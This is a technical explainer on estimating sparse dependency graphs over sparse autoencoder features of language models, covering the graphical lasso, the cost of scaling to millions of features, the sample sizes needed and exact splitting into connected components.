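# Estimating sparse dependency graphs over millions of language-model features

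## What is a sparse dependency graph over a model's features?

A dependency graph is a diagram of how measured quantities are related. Each quantity is a point, and a line (an edge) joins two points when their quantities stay related after accounting for all the others. The graph is sparse when most pairs have no edge. Biologists use such graphs to study proteins. For example, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, drew one over 11 proteins measured in 7,466 cells. Researchers who study the internals of language models want to draw one over features, the units into which a sparse autoencoder breaks up a model's internal activity. A single autoencoder can have thousands to tens of millions of features, and a list of them does not show how they are related.

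### Sparse autoencoders and their activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the activation vector. Single entries of that vector are often hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. (Not everyone accepts this. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible as they stand, in which case nobody needs a second model to untangle them.)

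A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a second model. It rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, it takes an activation vector a and computes

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has p entries, one for each feature, and p is usually much larger than the length of a. The function σ turns negative values into zeros. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction â when it is active. Training brings â closer to a while keeping most of f at zero, either by penalizing the size of the activations or by keeping only the k largest. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list some of the resulting features, including the Byzantine Empire, two-digit numbers between 10 and 20, and things that end in "it".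 Many papers call the unit a latent and reserve "feature" for the property of the model that the unit may capture. The looser usage, which calls the unit itself a feature, is also common and is simpler.

Running the model over n tokens and recording f for each gives a table X with n rows and p columns. Almost all of its entries are zero. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined has about 16,000 features, of which 59 are non-zero on an average token, so more than 99.6 per cent of its table is zeros. Each column represents one feature and has a positive number only at the tokens where that feature "fires".

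SAEs are less favored than when this work began. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority in 2025, after simple baselines beat them at detecting and steering known concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from explaining models completely and towards safety work expected to be useful within 6 to 18 months. SAE research continues, however. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variant in June, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still good at finding concepts nobody specified in advance, which is also what one would want a feature graph to do.

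### Covariance, precision and partial correlation

To compute the covariance of two features, we subtract the mean from each of their columns in X, multiply the columns entry by entry, and average over the n tokens. Doing this for every pair gives the p by p sample covariance matrix S. If we first divide each feature by its standard deviation, S becomes a correlation matrix, with ones on the diagonal and the ordinary, or marginal, correlations everywhere else.

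Marginal correlations make a poor graph because they mix direct and indirect relations. *Methods for Recovering Conditional Independence Graphs* (Shrivastava and Chajewska, 2022) gives the example of study, grades and graduation. Students who study get better grades, and students with better grades are more likely to graduate, so study and graduation are correlated. But if you already know a student's grades, learning whether they studied tells you nothing more about whether they will graduate.

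For example, suppose A, B and C are standardised features. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do B and C, and A and C are connected only through B. The correlation between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, high enough that almost any cut-off on marginal correlation would join them.

Now remove B. The best linear prediction of A from B is 0.8B, and the best prediction of C is also 0.8B. What is left over is A − 0.8B and C − 0.8B, and the covariance of these two remainders is 0.64 − 0.64 − 0.64 + 0.64 = 0. This is the partial correlation: the correlation of two features once the best linear prediction from all the others has been taken out of both. (With three features, "all the others" is only B.)

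The inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix and written Θ, gives the partial correlations for all pairs without running these regressions pair by pair. The partial correlation of features i and j equals −Θij / √(Θii Θjj). In the example, the diagonal of Θ is 2.78, 4.56 and 2.78, and the rest is as follows.

| Pair | Marginal correlation | Entry in Θ | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
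| A–B | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.62 |
| B–C | 0.80 | −2.22 | 0.62 |
| A–C | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

An edge connects each pair of variables whose entry in Θ is nonzero. The graph here is the chain A–B–C, as expected. For Gaussian data, a missing edge means that the two variables are independent given the rest. Feature activations are far from Gaussian, so for them a missing edge guarantees only something weaker than independence.

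Two features can also have an edge between them when their marginal correlation is exactly zero. Suppose that A and C are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with B, because B tends to fire when either of them does. The partial correlation of A and C given B is then −0.36 / 0.64, or about −0.56, which is quite a strong edge. Any shortcut that discards pairs because their marginal correlation is small can therefore miss edges like this one.

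### From the data to the graph

With real data, we have S and want Θ, but we can't get it by inverting S when there are more features than tokens. After subtracting the means, n rows of data span at most n − 1 dimensions. If p is larger than that, some weighted sums of features have a variance of exactly zero in the sample, and inverting S would mean dividing by those zeros. A feature that never fires in the sample also prevents inversion, however large n is, because its row in S is all zeros.

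Having more tokens than features removes the first obstacle but does not yield a graph. The inverse is noisy unless n is much larger than p, and its entries are almost never exactly zero, so treating every nonzero entry as an edge would connect nearly every pair of features. Choosing a cut-off by hand is risky at this scale. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, and a test that wrongly accepts one absent edge in a thousand would produce about 128,000 false edges. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example of this mistake, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis had not been corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports that SAEs, too, can yield plausible explanations of networks with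 random weights. It argues for treating interpretability findings as statistical estimates with uncertainty attached, which applies equally to the edges in a feature graph.

The standard way to get a graph out of S is the graphical lasso. In the form used by Mazumder and Hastie (2012), in *The Graphical Lasso*, it picks the positive definite matrix Θ that minimises

−log det Θ + tr(SΘ) + λ Σ|Θij|

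The first two terms sum to the negative log-likelihood of Gaussian data, up to constants. As Θ grows, −log det Θ gets smaller and tr(SΘ) gets larger, fastest in the directions in which the data vary most. The sum is smallest at Θ = S⁻¹, when that inverse exists. When it doesn't, the data have no variance in some directions, and Θ can grow in those directions without increasing tr(SΘ), so the sum has no minimum.

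The third term adds up the absolute values of the entries of Θ and multiplies the total by λ, the penalty. Some versions leave the diagonal of Θ out of the sum. The term stops the runaway growth, so a solution exists even with far fewer tokens than features. It also produces exact zeros, because the absolute value has a kink at zero and an entry stays there unless moving it improves the likelihood by more than λ per unit. A larger λ gives fewer edges. With plenty of data and few variables, the penalty may not help. On the 11 proteins, Friedman and colleagues found by cross-validation that the model without a penalty predicted best.

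The penalty can add an edge that the true graph lacks, as the chain shows. This happens even when the objective uses the exact correlations of A, B and C, with no sampling noise. Under the optimality conditions given by Mazumder and Hastie, each fitted covariance differs from its entry in S by at most λ, and by exactly λ wherever Θ has a non-zero entry. With λ set to 0.1, the fitted variances therefore rise to 1.1, and the fitted covariances of A–B and B–C shrink to 0.7. Without an edge between A and C, their fitted covariance would be 0.7 × 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.45, which is more than 0.1 below the exact value of 0.64. The estimator therefore joins A and C, with a partial correlation of 0.14.

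The false edge persists at every λ below 0.62, and the true edges vanish at 0.8. The graph has the correct edges only when λ is between those values, and the estimated strengths there are far too small. If the two links had correlations of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the false edge would never appear. Identifying which entries are zero, which statisticians call support recovery, is a different goal from estimating the strengths accurately. Strongly correlated features make support recovery harder.

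*Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical LASSO* (2025) points out that changing a variable's units can also change the graph, because the penalty applies to the raw entries of Θ. SAE features differ considerably in their typical activation, which is a reason to standardise them first. The same paper proposes penalising the partial correlations instead. This removes the dependence on units but makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

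### What researchers hope to read from the edges

Five kinds of relation come up most often. Duplicated features are two units that fire on the same tokens for the same reason. A feature has split when several narrower units replace a single broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". They do not consider such splits a problem in themselves, because the pieces are easy to recognise.

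Absorption occurs when a general feature doesn't fire on tokens where it should, and a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on words starting with S, but not on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a component for "starts with S". The training objective encourages this because one active feature is sparser than two and the reconstruction is just as good. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, adds that absorption is often partial, with the general feature still firing but only weakly.

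Mutual exclusion between two features means that the presence of one makes the other unlikely or impossible. A hub is a feature with edges to unusually many others.

The sign of an edge does not reliably show which of these relations holds between two features. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data in which a general concept was present 25 per cent of the time and a specific one 5 per cent, always together with the general one. Features that tracked these concepts faithfully would have a correlation of about +0.40. Instead, the SAE learned to switch the general feature off whenever the specific one was present. The two features then fire 20 and 5 per cent of the time and never together, so their correlation is about −0.11, and a parent and its child look like features that exclude each other. The pieces of a split feature, such as one for commas and one for periods,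 look similar because no token is both. A negative edge could therefore result from absorption, splitting or plain exclusion, and other information is needed to tell which.

### Neighbouring measures

The most obvious source of that information is the decoder. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions indicates whether two features add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average similarity between features and their nearest neighbours as a sign that several of them carry the same information. In the artificial example above, the two features would have a cosine of about 0.7, which reveals the absorption. In real cases the cosine can be much lower. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but it compensated by firing about five times as strongly as the general feature.

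The similarity between two features' decoder directions does not determine whether they fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly, features with identical directions may never fire together and features with perpendicular directions may always do so. Decoder similarity can still be affected by co-occurrence in the training data. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), some of the similarity arose this way because SAEs that allowed too few active features per token mixed the directions of correlated concepts.

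Co-activation counts record when features fire. Suvorikova and colleagues use a normalised version, which averages the product of two features' activations and divides by their typical sizes to give a number between 0 and 1. This number cannot be negative, because activations cannot be, and it ignores third features, so A and C in the chain would score high. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) reviews methods that organise features by co-activation or into hierarchies, and finds that they do not specify lasting relations between individual features. A precision matrix is one way to specify these relations.

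The arrows in a causal circuit, by contrast, stand for the effects of interventions. To find out whether the "short" feature mattered, Chanin and colleagues set its activation to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped. The effect was far larger than for any other feature. It disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, so that component was responsible for the effect. A partial correlation could not have shown this. An SAE computes all its features at once from the same activation vector, so on a given token none of them can act on another. An edge between two features in the dependency graph may reflect regularities in the text, earlier computation in the model or the way the SAE was trained, and we cannot tell these sources apart from the precision matrix alone.

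## How large is the problem for a dictionary of millions of features?

Both S and Θ have a row and a column for every feature, so the width of the dictionary, p, determines the size of the estimation problem. Most public SAEs have between 16,000 and 260,000 features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) offers SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models with widths from about 16,000 to about a million. It includes SAEs with 131,072 features for every layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, but million-feature SAEs for only three layers each of two models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), also stops at a million. *Llama Scope* (2024) offers SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 features, and Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has the same range. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections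 and lists no SAE with more than 256,000 features, though it omits the million-feature SAEs for Gemma.

OpenAI and Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries on their own models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest had 33,554,432 features, which appears to be the most in any published dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire has since trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens to train the SAE, but does not give its width.

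Larger totals usually come from adding up many separate dictionaries. The first Gemma collection has more than 30 million features across more than 400 SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, lets users search 50 million features and other vectors. Each dictionary is a separate estimation problem unless the graph includes edges between layers.

Width can also overstate the problem, because some features are dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of their 1-million-feature dictionary was dead, 35 per cent of the 4-million one and 65 per cent of the 34-million one, which leaves about 12 million live features in the largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share of their 16-million-feature dictionary to 7 per cent, mainly by changing the initialisation and adding a loss term that gives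 dead features something to reconstruct. Their dictionary therefore has about 15 million live features, more than the 34-million one.

### Memory and arithmetic

A dictionary of p features has p(p − 1)/2 pairs. S is symmetric, so each pair needs to be stored only once, commonly as a 4-byte number.

| Dictionary | Features | Pairs | Memory at 4 bytes a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, common width | 131,072 | 8.6 × 10⁹ | 34 GB |
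| Gemma 2, widest | 1,048,576 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 TB |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, live features only | 12 million | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 290 TB |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 510 TB |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, all features | 33,554,432 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 PB |

At 131,072 features the whole matrix fits in the memory of one good server. At 34 million it needs a storage cluster.

Computation grows faster than memory, because inverting a dense p by p matrix takes on the order of p³ operations. The largest Claude dictionary is 256 times as wide as the common Gemma one, so it has about 65,000 times as many feature pairs, and its matrix takes about 17 million times as much work to invert. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, p³ operations would take about two seconds for 131,072 features and about 14 months for 34 million. Many graphical lasso solvers repeat work of this order at every step.

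The finished graph, by contrast, is small. If each of the 34 million features had 20 edges, a list of all the edges with their strengths would take about 4 GB. Computing the graph is difficult because the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually dense within each connected component. A solver that keeps the fitted covariance (the inverse of Θ) in memory therefore has to store a value for every pair of features, even when Θ has few edges.

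### What sparse activations save

Most entries of X are zero, so the first step, computing S, takes far less computation and storage than you would expect from the table. We go through the text one token at a time, list the active features, and for each pair on the list add the product of the two activations to that pair's running total. We compute and store nothing for pairs that never fire together.

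A token with 100 active features yields 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so a billion tokens require about 5 × 10¹² updates. Even if every update involved a different pair, the updates would cover less than 1 per cent of the pairs in the 34-million-feature dictionary, and in practice many of them repeat pairs.

The saving depends on how many features are active per token. A hundred is a reasonable figure for the public SAEs, since *Qwen-Scope* keeps 50 or 100 and McDougall and colleagues aimed for between 10 and 150. The Claude SAEs averaged somewhat under 300. At 300, each token yields 44,850 pairs, and the billion tokens could update up to 8 per cent of the matrix. With 100 active features and a dictionary of 131,072, there may be no saving in memory, because the 5 × 10¹² updates average almost 600 per pair. There is still a large saving in computation, because multiplying out all the pairs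 on every token, zeros included, would take 1.7 million times as many operations.

Covariance also requires subtracting the means, which seems to spoil this. A feature with mean 0.01 that is silent on a token has the value −0.01 there after centring, so the centred table has hardly any zeros. But there is no need to form that table. If μ is the vector of feature means, expanding the product gives

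S = (1/n) XᵀX − μμᵀ

The first term is the sparse table of running totals. The second is a rank-one matrix, so p numbers determine all of its entries. If two features never fire together, their covariance is −μᵢμⱼ, which we can compute whenever we need it. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation only rescales both terms, so the correlation matrix is also sparse plus rank one.

We can even do without the sparse table. Many algorithms only need the product of S with some vector v, which equals (1/n) Xᵀ(Xv) − μ(μᵀv). Computing it takes two passes over the non-zero entries of X. For a billion tokens with 100 active features each, those entries take about 800 GB, at 4 bytes for the feature's index and 4 for its activation. That is much less than the running totals might take, and less than the model's own activations. Goodfire's stored activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33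 TB after compression, while the non-zero entries of X for the same tokens would take about 2.4 TB.

### How often features fire

With 100 of 131,072 features active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 1,300. For the 12 million live features of the largest Claude dictionary, the average is at most one in 40,000. Most features fire less often than this, because a few very common ones raise the average.

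Lieberum and colleagues measured firing rates over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for six SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 to 524,000 features. Most features fired less often in the wider dictionaries, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the firing rate roughly follows a bell curve, whose peak also shifts to lower rates as the dictionary grows. These measurements are least reliable for the rarest features. The Gemma sample contains about 20 million tokens and Gao and colleagues' sample 15 million, so a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would appear only once or twice in either, if at all.

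Dense features are at the other extreme. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, were always the same. One fires more and more as the text goes on and is active on about 40 per cent of tokens, while the other fires less and less and is active on about 35 per cent. They also found pairs of dense features pointing in opposite directions, which they suspected were caused by a failure of optimisation.

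Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training procedure. They removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features, which did not happen when they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features instead. Longer training did not get rid of the dense features. This is good evidence that the model itself carries signals that are nearly always on, such as position in the text. McDougall and colleagues were still able to train an SAE without dense features by adding a penalty on frequent firing, which eliminated every feature that fired more than 10 per cent of the time.

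Dense features increase the memory needed to estimate a dependency graph, but by a manageable amount. A feature active on 40 per cent of tokens eventually fires alongside nearly every other feature, so nearly every entry in its row of the running totals has to be stored. In the 34-million dictionary a full row takes 134 MB, and a hundred of them take 13 GB. Dense features are also the easiest to estimate. For example, two features that each fire on 30 per cent of tokens, but never together, have a correlation of about −0.43.

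It is less certain how the rates continue beyond the features found so far. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, assumes by default that the rates fall off as a power law, as does *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). In the simplest version of the latter's model, a wider SAE adds features in order of frequency, from common to rare. But some things a model represents vary continuously, like the position of a point on a circle, and an SAE can keep improving its score by adding units that each cover a smaller part of that circle. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million distinct features because nearly all the other units went to a single common feature. Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs do this. If they do, much of a very large graph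 would consist of fragments of the same few features.

### What a sample of tokens can resolve

Suppose that two features are unrelated. Over n independent tokens their sample correlation will still typically miss zero by about 1/√n. With p features there are about p²/2 chances for an unusually large miss. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of M errors is about √(2 log M) times the typical one, where log is the natural logarithm. Putting in M = p²/2 gives a worst error of roughly

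2 √(log p / n)

This is where the √(log p / n) term in the theory of sparse graphs comes from. The usual advice is to set the penalty λ to a multiple of this term, so that correlations due to chance stay below λ.

By this formula, the worst error grows very slowly with the number of features. With a billion tokens, it is about 0.00022 for 131,072 features and 0.00026 for 34 million.

But the formula assumes that no single token has much influence, which is false for rare features. A feature that fires once per million tokens, always with the same strength, fires about 1,000 times in a billion tokens. After standardising, its value is about 1,000 when it fires and −0.001 when it does not. If two such features are independent, the expected number of times they fire together in the whole sample is 0.001. Their correlation is −0.000001 if they never fire together, but a single token on which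 both fire adds 1,000 × 1,000 / 10⁹ = 0.001, about four times the supposed worst error.

A million features of this kind form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. About 500 million pairs would fire together exactly once by chance, about 250,000 would do so twice, and fewer than 100 would do so three times. It's unlikely that any pair would do so four times. So a billion tokens is enough to find rare features that really do fire together, even if they do so on only 4 of their 1,000 occasions, as long as we ignore pairs with fewer joint firings.

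These counts are optimistic, because tokens are not independent. Text stays on a topic, and Sun and colleagues describe features that remain active over long stretches. A thousand firings may come from a few dozen documents, and two features that appear in the same document by chance can fire together many times within it. It is therefore safer to count the documents in which both features fire than to count the tokens.

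Mutual exclusion is much harder to detect, because rare features that are independent will also usually show no joint firings unless the sample is very large. Even with enough tokens to expect three joint firings from an independent pair, it would show none about 5 per cent of the time. For features that each fire once per million tokens, we would need 3 trillion tokens to expect three, even to test a single pair with no correction for the number of pairs.

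Wider dictionaries make this worse. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word occurs in text. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens, or about 80 times in a billion.

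If the rarest features fire at a rate of about 1/p, where p is the number of live features, each fires about n/p times in n tokens, and two independent ones fire together about n/p² times. The sample therefore has to grow in proportion to p to keep the number of firings per feature constant, and in proportion to p² to test whether two features exclude each other. With 12 million live features, we would need about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens to expect two independent rare features to fire together three times. That is about 10,000 times as many tokens as OpenAI used to train its 16-million-feature dictionary.

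SAE training does not supply data at this rate. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for SAEs trained on GPT-4 to converge grew only as about p^0.65, though they note that this cannot continue forever. The Gemma SAEs with 131,072 features were trained on about 61,000 tokens per feature, and OpenAI's largest on about 2,500. Estimating the graph from the training text will therefore provide less evidence per feature as the dictionary grows.

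### Computing power or more data?

More computing power solves the problems of storing and inverting larger matrices, and it lets a solver reach the exact optimum instead of stopping early, but it doesn't add firings to the sample. Even with an exact solution for 34 million features on a billion tokens, we would have to treat the rarest pairs as unrelated or rely on one or two joint firings.

More data helps with those pairs, but it requires running the model over new text, which takes computing too. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine, so ten machines needed six hours for 3 billion tokens. The same ten machines would need about 250 days for 3 trillion tokens and about a century for 4.3 × 10¹⁴. Smaller models run faster, but it would be hard to make up a factor of 10,000 that way.

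One could instead choose text in which the rare features fire. This gives more firings per token but changes which features occur together, so the covariance no longer matches that of ordinary text unless the sample is reweighted. One could also drop every feature with too few firings, which saves memory. But this removes the rare, specific features, and finding those is a large part of the reason for training a wide dictionary.

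## When can the problem be split into parts without changing the answer?

The graphical lasso solution often splits into separate groups of features, with no edges between groups. If we knew the groups in advance, we could solve each one separately. When running time grows as p³, solving two equal halves takes a quarter as long in total as solving the whole problem.

We can find the groups without solving anything. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, proved that it is enough to link every pair of features whose covariance in S is larger than λ in absolute value. The connected components of these links are exactly the connected components of the graphical lasso solution at that λ. Witten, Friedman and Simon discovered the same rule independently, in *New Insights and Faster Computations for the Graphical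 Lasso*. (A link here always means a large marginal covariance, and an edge a non-zero entry in Θ.)

*The cluster graphical lasso for improved estimation of Gaussian graphical models* (Tan, Witten and Shojaie, 2013) gives a small example with four standardised variables.

| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

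With λ at 0.79, only variables 1 and 2 are linked, so the groups are {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. With λ at 0.55, variable 3 joins the first group because it is linked to variable 1, even though its correlation with variable 2 is below λ. Once λ is below 0.3, all four variables form one group.

### Why the rule is exact

The proof uses the optimality conditions that produced the false edge in the chain A–B–C. Let W be the inverse of Θ, that is, the fitted covariance. Θ solves the graphical lasso problem if and only if

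- Wᵢᵢ = Sᵢᵢ + λ for every feature,
- Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ + λ · sign(Θᵢⱼ) wherever there is an edge,
- |Sᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ| ≤ λ wherever there is none.

If Θ has only zeros between two groups of features, and no other features link the groups indirectly, then its inverse W also has only zeros between them.

Suppose the links divide the features into groups, with no links between groups. We can solve the graphical lasso for each group separately, place the solutions along the diagonal of one large matrix, and fill the rest with zeros. The conditions hold within each group because we have just solved that problem. For two features in different groups, Θᵢⱼ and Wᵢⱼ are both zero, so the third condition becomes |Sᵢⱼ| ≤ λ, which holds because the features would otherwise be linked. The large matrix therefore meets all the conditions. Since the problem has only one solution, this matrix is the solution, and the estimated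 graph has no edges between groups.

Conversely, if two features are in different components of the solution, Θᵢⱼ and Wᵢⱼ are again both zero, so |Sᵢⱼ| ≤ λ and the features have no link. The two ways of dividing the features are therefore the same.

### Edges inside a component

The rule finds the groups but not the edges within them. In the chain, A and C have a correlation of 0.64, so they are linked when λ is 0.63, but the solution has no edge between them.

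The solution can also have an edge between two features that have no link. In the earlier example, A and C are uncorrelated but each has a correlation of 0.6 with B. With λ at 0.1, A and C have no link, yet the solution gives them an edge with a partial correlation of about −0.15. The component rule keeps this edge because A and C are in the same group through B, whereas a shortcut that discards weakly correlated pairs would lose it. Once λ reaches about 0.16, the penalty removes the edge, even if a solver works on all three features at once.

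Raising λ can only remove links, so components can split but never merge. A machine that has the data for one component can therefore compute that part of the solution for every higher λ without data from the others, which helps when we want solutions for many values of λ. Raising λ can still add edges to the solution, as it does with the false A–C edge in the chain.

Tan and colleagues noticed that lowering λ gives the same groups as single-linkage clustering, which starts with every variable alone and repeatedly merges the two groups with the most strongly correlated pair between them. One strong correlation is enough to merge two groups, however weakly their other members are related, and this becomes important for large dictionaries.

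### Other penalties and several graphs at once

Because the conditions apply λ to one pair at a time, the rule still works if different pairs have different penalties. It also works for the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squares of the entries. Atchadé, Mazumder and Chen (2015), in *Scalable Algorithms for Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization*, show that only the part of the penalty on absolute values affects the groups. If that part has weight αλ, the links are the covariances above αλ. (Their theorem as printed also equates the edges inside each group, but the proof covers only the groups.)

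*Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (Vu, 2018) extends the splitting to a wide class of estimators that penalise absolute values, including a sparse form of principal components analysis. Its example uses 502 votes by 100 US senators. With a penalty of 0.7, the estimates from both methods stay within the single-linkage clusters, and large parts of the two main parties appear as blocks.

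The class also includes the Ising model, which describes variables that are either on or off, so it seems a better match for SAE features than a Gaussian. Vu's version lacks a term for how often each variable is on, which rare features would need. But the proof above still works if we add an unpenalised one for each feature. Separate groups are then independent in the fitted model, so the fitted covariances between them are zero, and we link two features when the covariance of their on–off values exceeds λ.

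A recent extension covers several graphs over the same variables, so one could use it to compare the same dictionary on, say, code and fiction. Wang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Semismooth Newton-Based Proximal Augmented Lagrangian Method for Joint Estimation*, penalise the size of each entry with weight μ₁ and the difference between corresponding entries in each pair of graphs with weight μ₂. For two graphs, their condition for splitting is that, for every pair of features in different groups, neither covariance exceeds μ₁ + μ₂ in absolute value and their average does not exceed μ₁ in absolute value. A pair can therefore have a fairly large covariance in one kind of text without forcing its groups together, provided the covariance in the other kind keeps the average within this limit. Their theorem covers any number of graphs, whereas earlier work had proved it for two graphs with this penalty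 and for more than two with a related one. Wang and colleagues note that small penalties still produce few separate groups.

### How much time splitting saves

Checking every entry of S takes on the order of p² operations, and the solver then needs roughly the sum of the cubes of the group sizes, instead of p³. For SAE features, the check itself can take fewer than p² operations. Two standardised features that never fire together have a negative correlation of magnitude at most about the square root of the product of their firing rates. With λ at 0.01, they can have a link only if that product is above roughly one in 10,000. So we only need to check pairs that have fired together and pairs common enough to exceed this threshold.

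An earlier and simpler shortcut removes single features. Banerjee, El Ghaoui and d'Aspremont showed in 2008 that a feature with no covariance above λ has no edges, and Witten and colleagues proved the converse. The only non-zero entry in Θ for such a feature is 1/(Sᵢᵢ + λ), so it needs no solver. This test removes dead features at any positive λ, if we leave their zero variances unscaled. The standard solver of the time updates one row of Θ at a time, and the result is all zeros exactly when no covariance in that row exceeds λ. Mazumder and Hastie point out that the solver could easily have used this test, but the software carried out the full optimisation for the row anyway.

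Witten and colleagues compared the two shortcuts on simulated data with 2,000 variables and 20 samples, choosing λ so that half of the variables had no edges. When the variables were independent, the original solver took 331 seconds, removing single variables cut this to 58 seconds, and splitting into groups cut it to 2.3. When every pair had a true correlation of 0.5, removing single variables cut the time from 469 seconds to 77, but splitting into groups gave no further gain, at 82 seconds, because most of the remaining variables formed a single group.

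Mazumder and Hastie tested the rule on measurements of gene activity. The times below are for GLASSO, the standard solver.

| Tissue samples | Genes (p) | Samples (n) | Average largest component | Time without splitting | Time with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, higher λ | 2,000 | 62 | 5 | 3,866 s | 0.02 s |
| Colon, lower λ | 2,000 | 62 | 727 | 13,214 s | 413 s |
| Various tissues | 4,718 | 385 | 330 | not feasible | 4.9 s |
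| Breast cancer | 24,481 | 295 | 461 | not feasible | 15.4 s |

The times for the colon data are totals for ten values of λ, and the others are averages for a single value. Splitting made the solver about 190,000 times faster at the higher penalties and 32 times faster at the lower ones. It made a second solver about 133,000 and 63 times faster, respectively. Once S was available, finding the components took a fraction of a second in every case.

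The breast-cancer result is impressive because it covers 24,481 genes, more than the number of features in the smallest public SAEs. But the 15-second time is for a graph whose largest component has about 461 genes. Witten and colleagues' estimate that 30,000 genes take a few minutes similarly assumes that most genes have no edges.

### Exact for the estimator, not for the true graph

The rule gives the same result as the graphical lasso at the chosen λ, including any mistakes. If λ is too high, the estimate splits groups of related features. In the example where A and C are related only given B, all three features separate once λ reaches 0.6. If λ is too low, chance correlations join unrelated groups.

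Banerjee and colleagues proposed a value of λ that limits the probability of joining two truly separate groups. Tan and colleagues object that this value doesn't prevent a true group from breaking up, and cite evidence that the resulting graphs can be too sparse. They prove that, for Gaussian data, clustering recovers the true groups with high probability if all covariances within each group exceed a multiple of √(log p / n).

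Families of SAE features are unlikely to meet this condition. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes families in which specific features all fire with a general one but rarely with one another. The covariances among the specific features are then close to zero, so the family is connected only through the general feature. Those links can also be weak. If features are either on or off, and the general one fires 100 times as often as a specific one, their correlation is at most about 0.1, even if the specific feature never fires without the general one, so any λ above 0.1 removes the link between them.

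### The giant component

Splitting helps only if the largest component is small enough to solve, and adding links can quickly make it too large. In a random graph, where links join randomly chosen pairs of features, all the components stay small as long as features have fewer than one link each on average. Above that average, a single giant component appears. It contains about 80 per cent of the features at an average of two links each, and 94 per cent at three.

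If 34 million features have an average of one link each, about 17 million pairs are linked, or 3 in every 100 million possible pairs.

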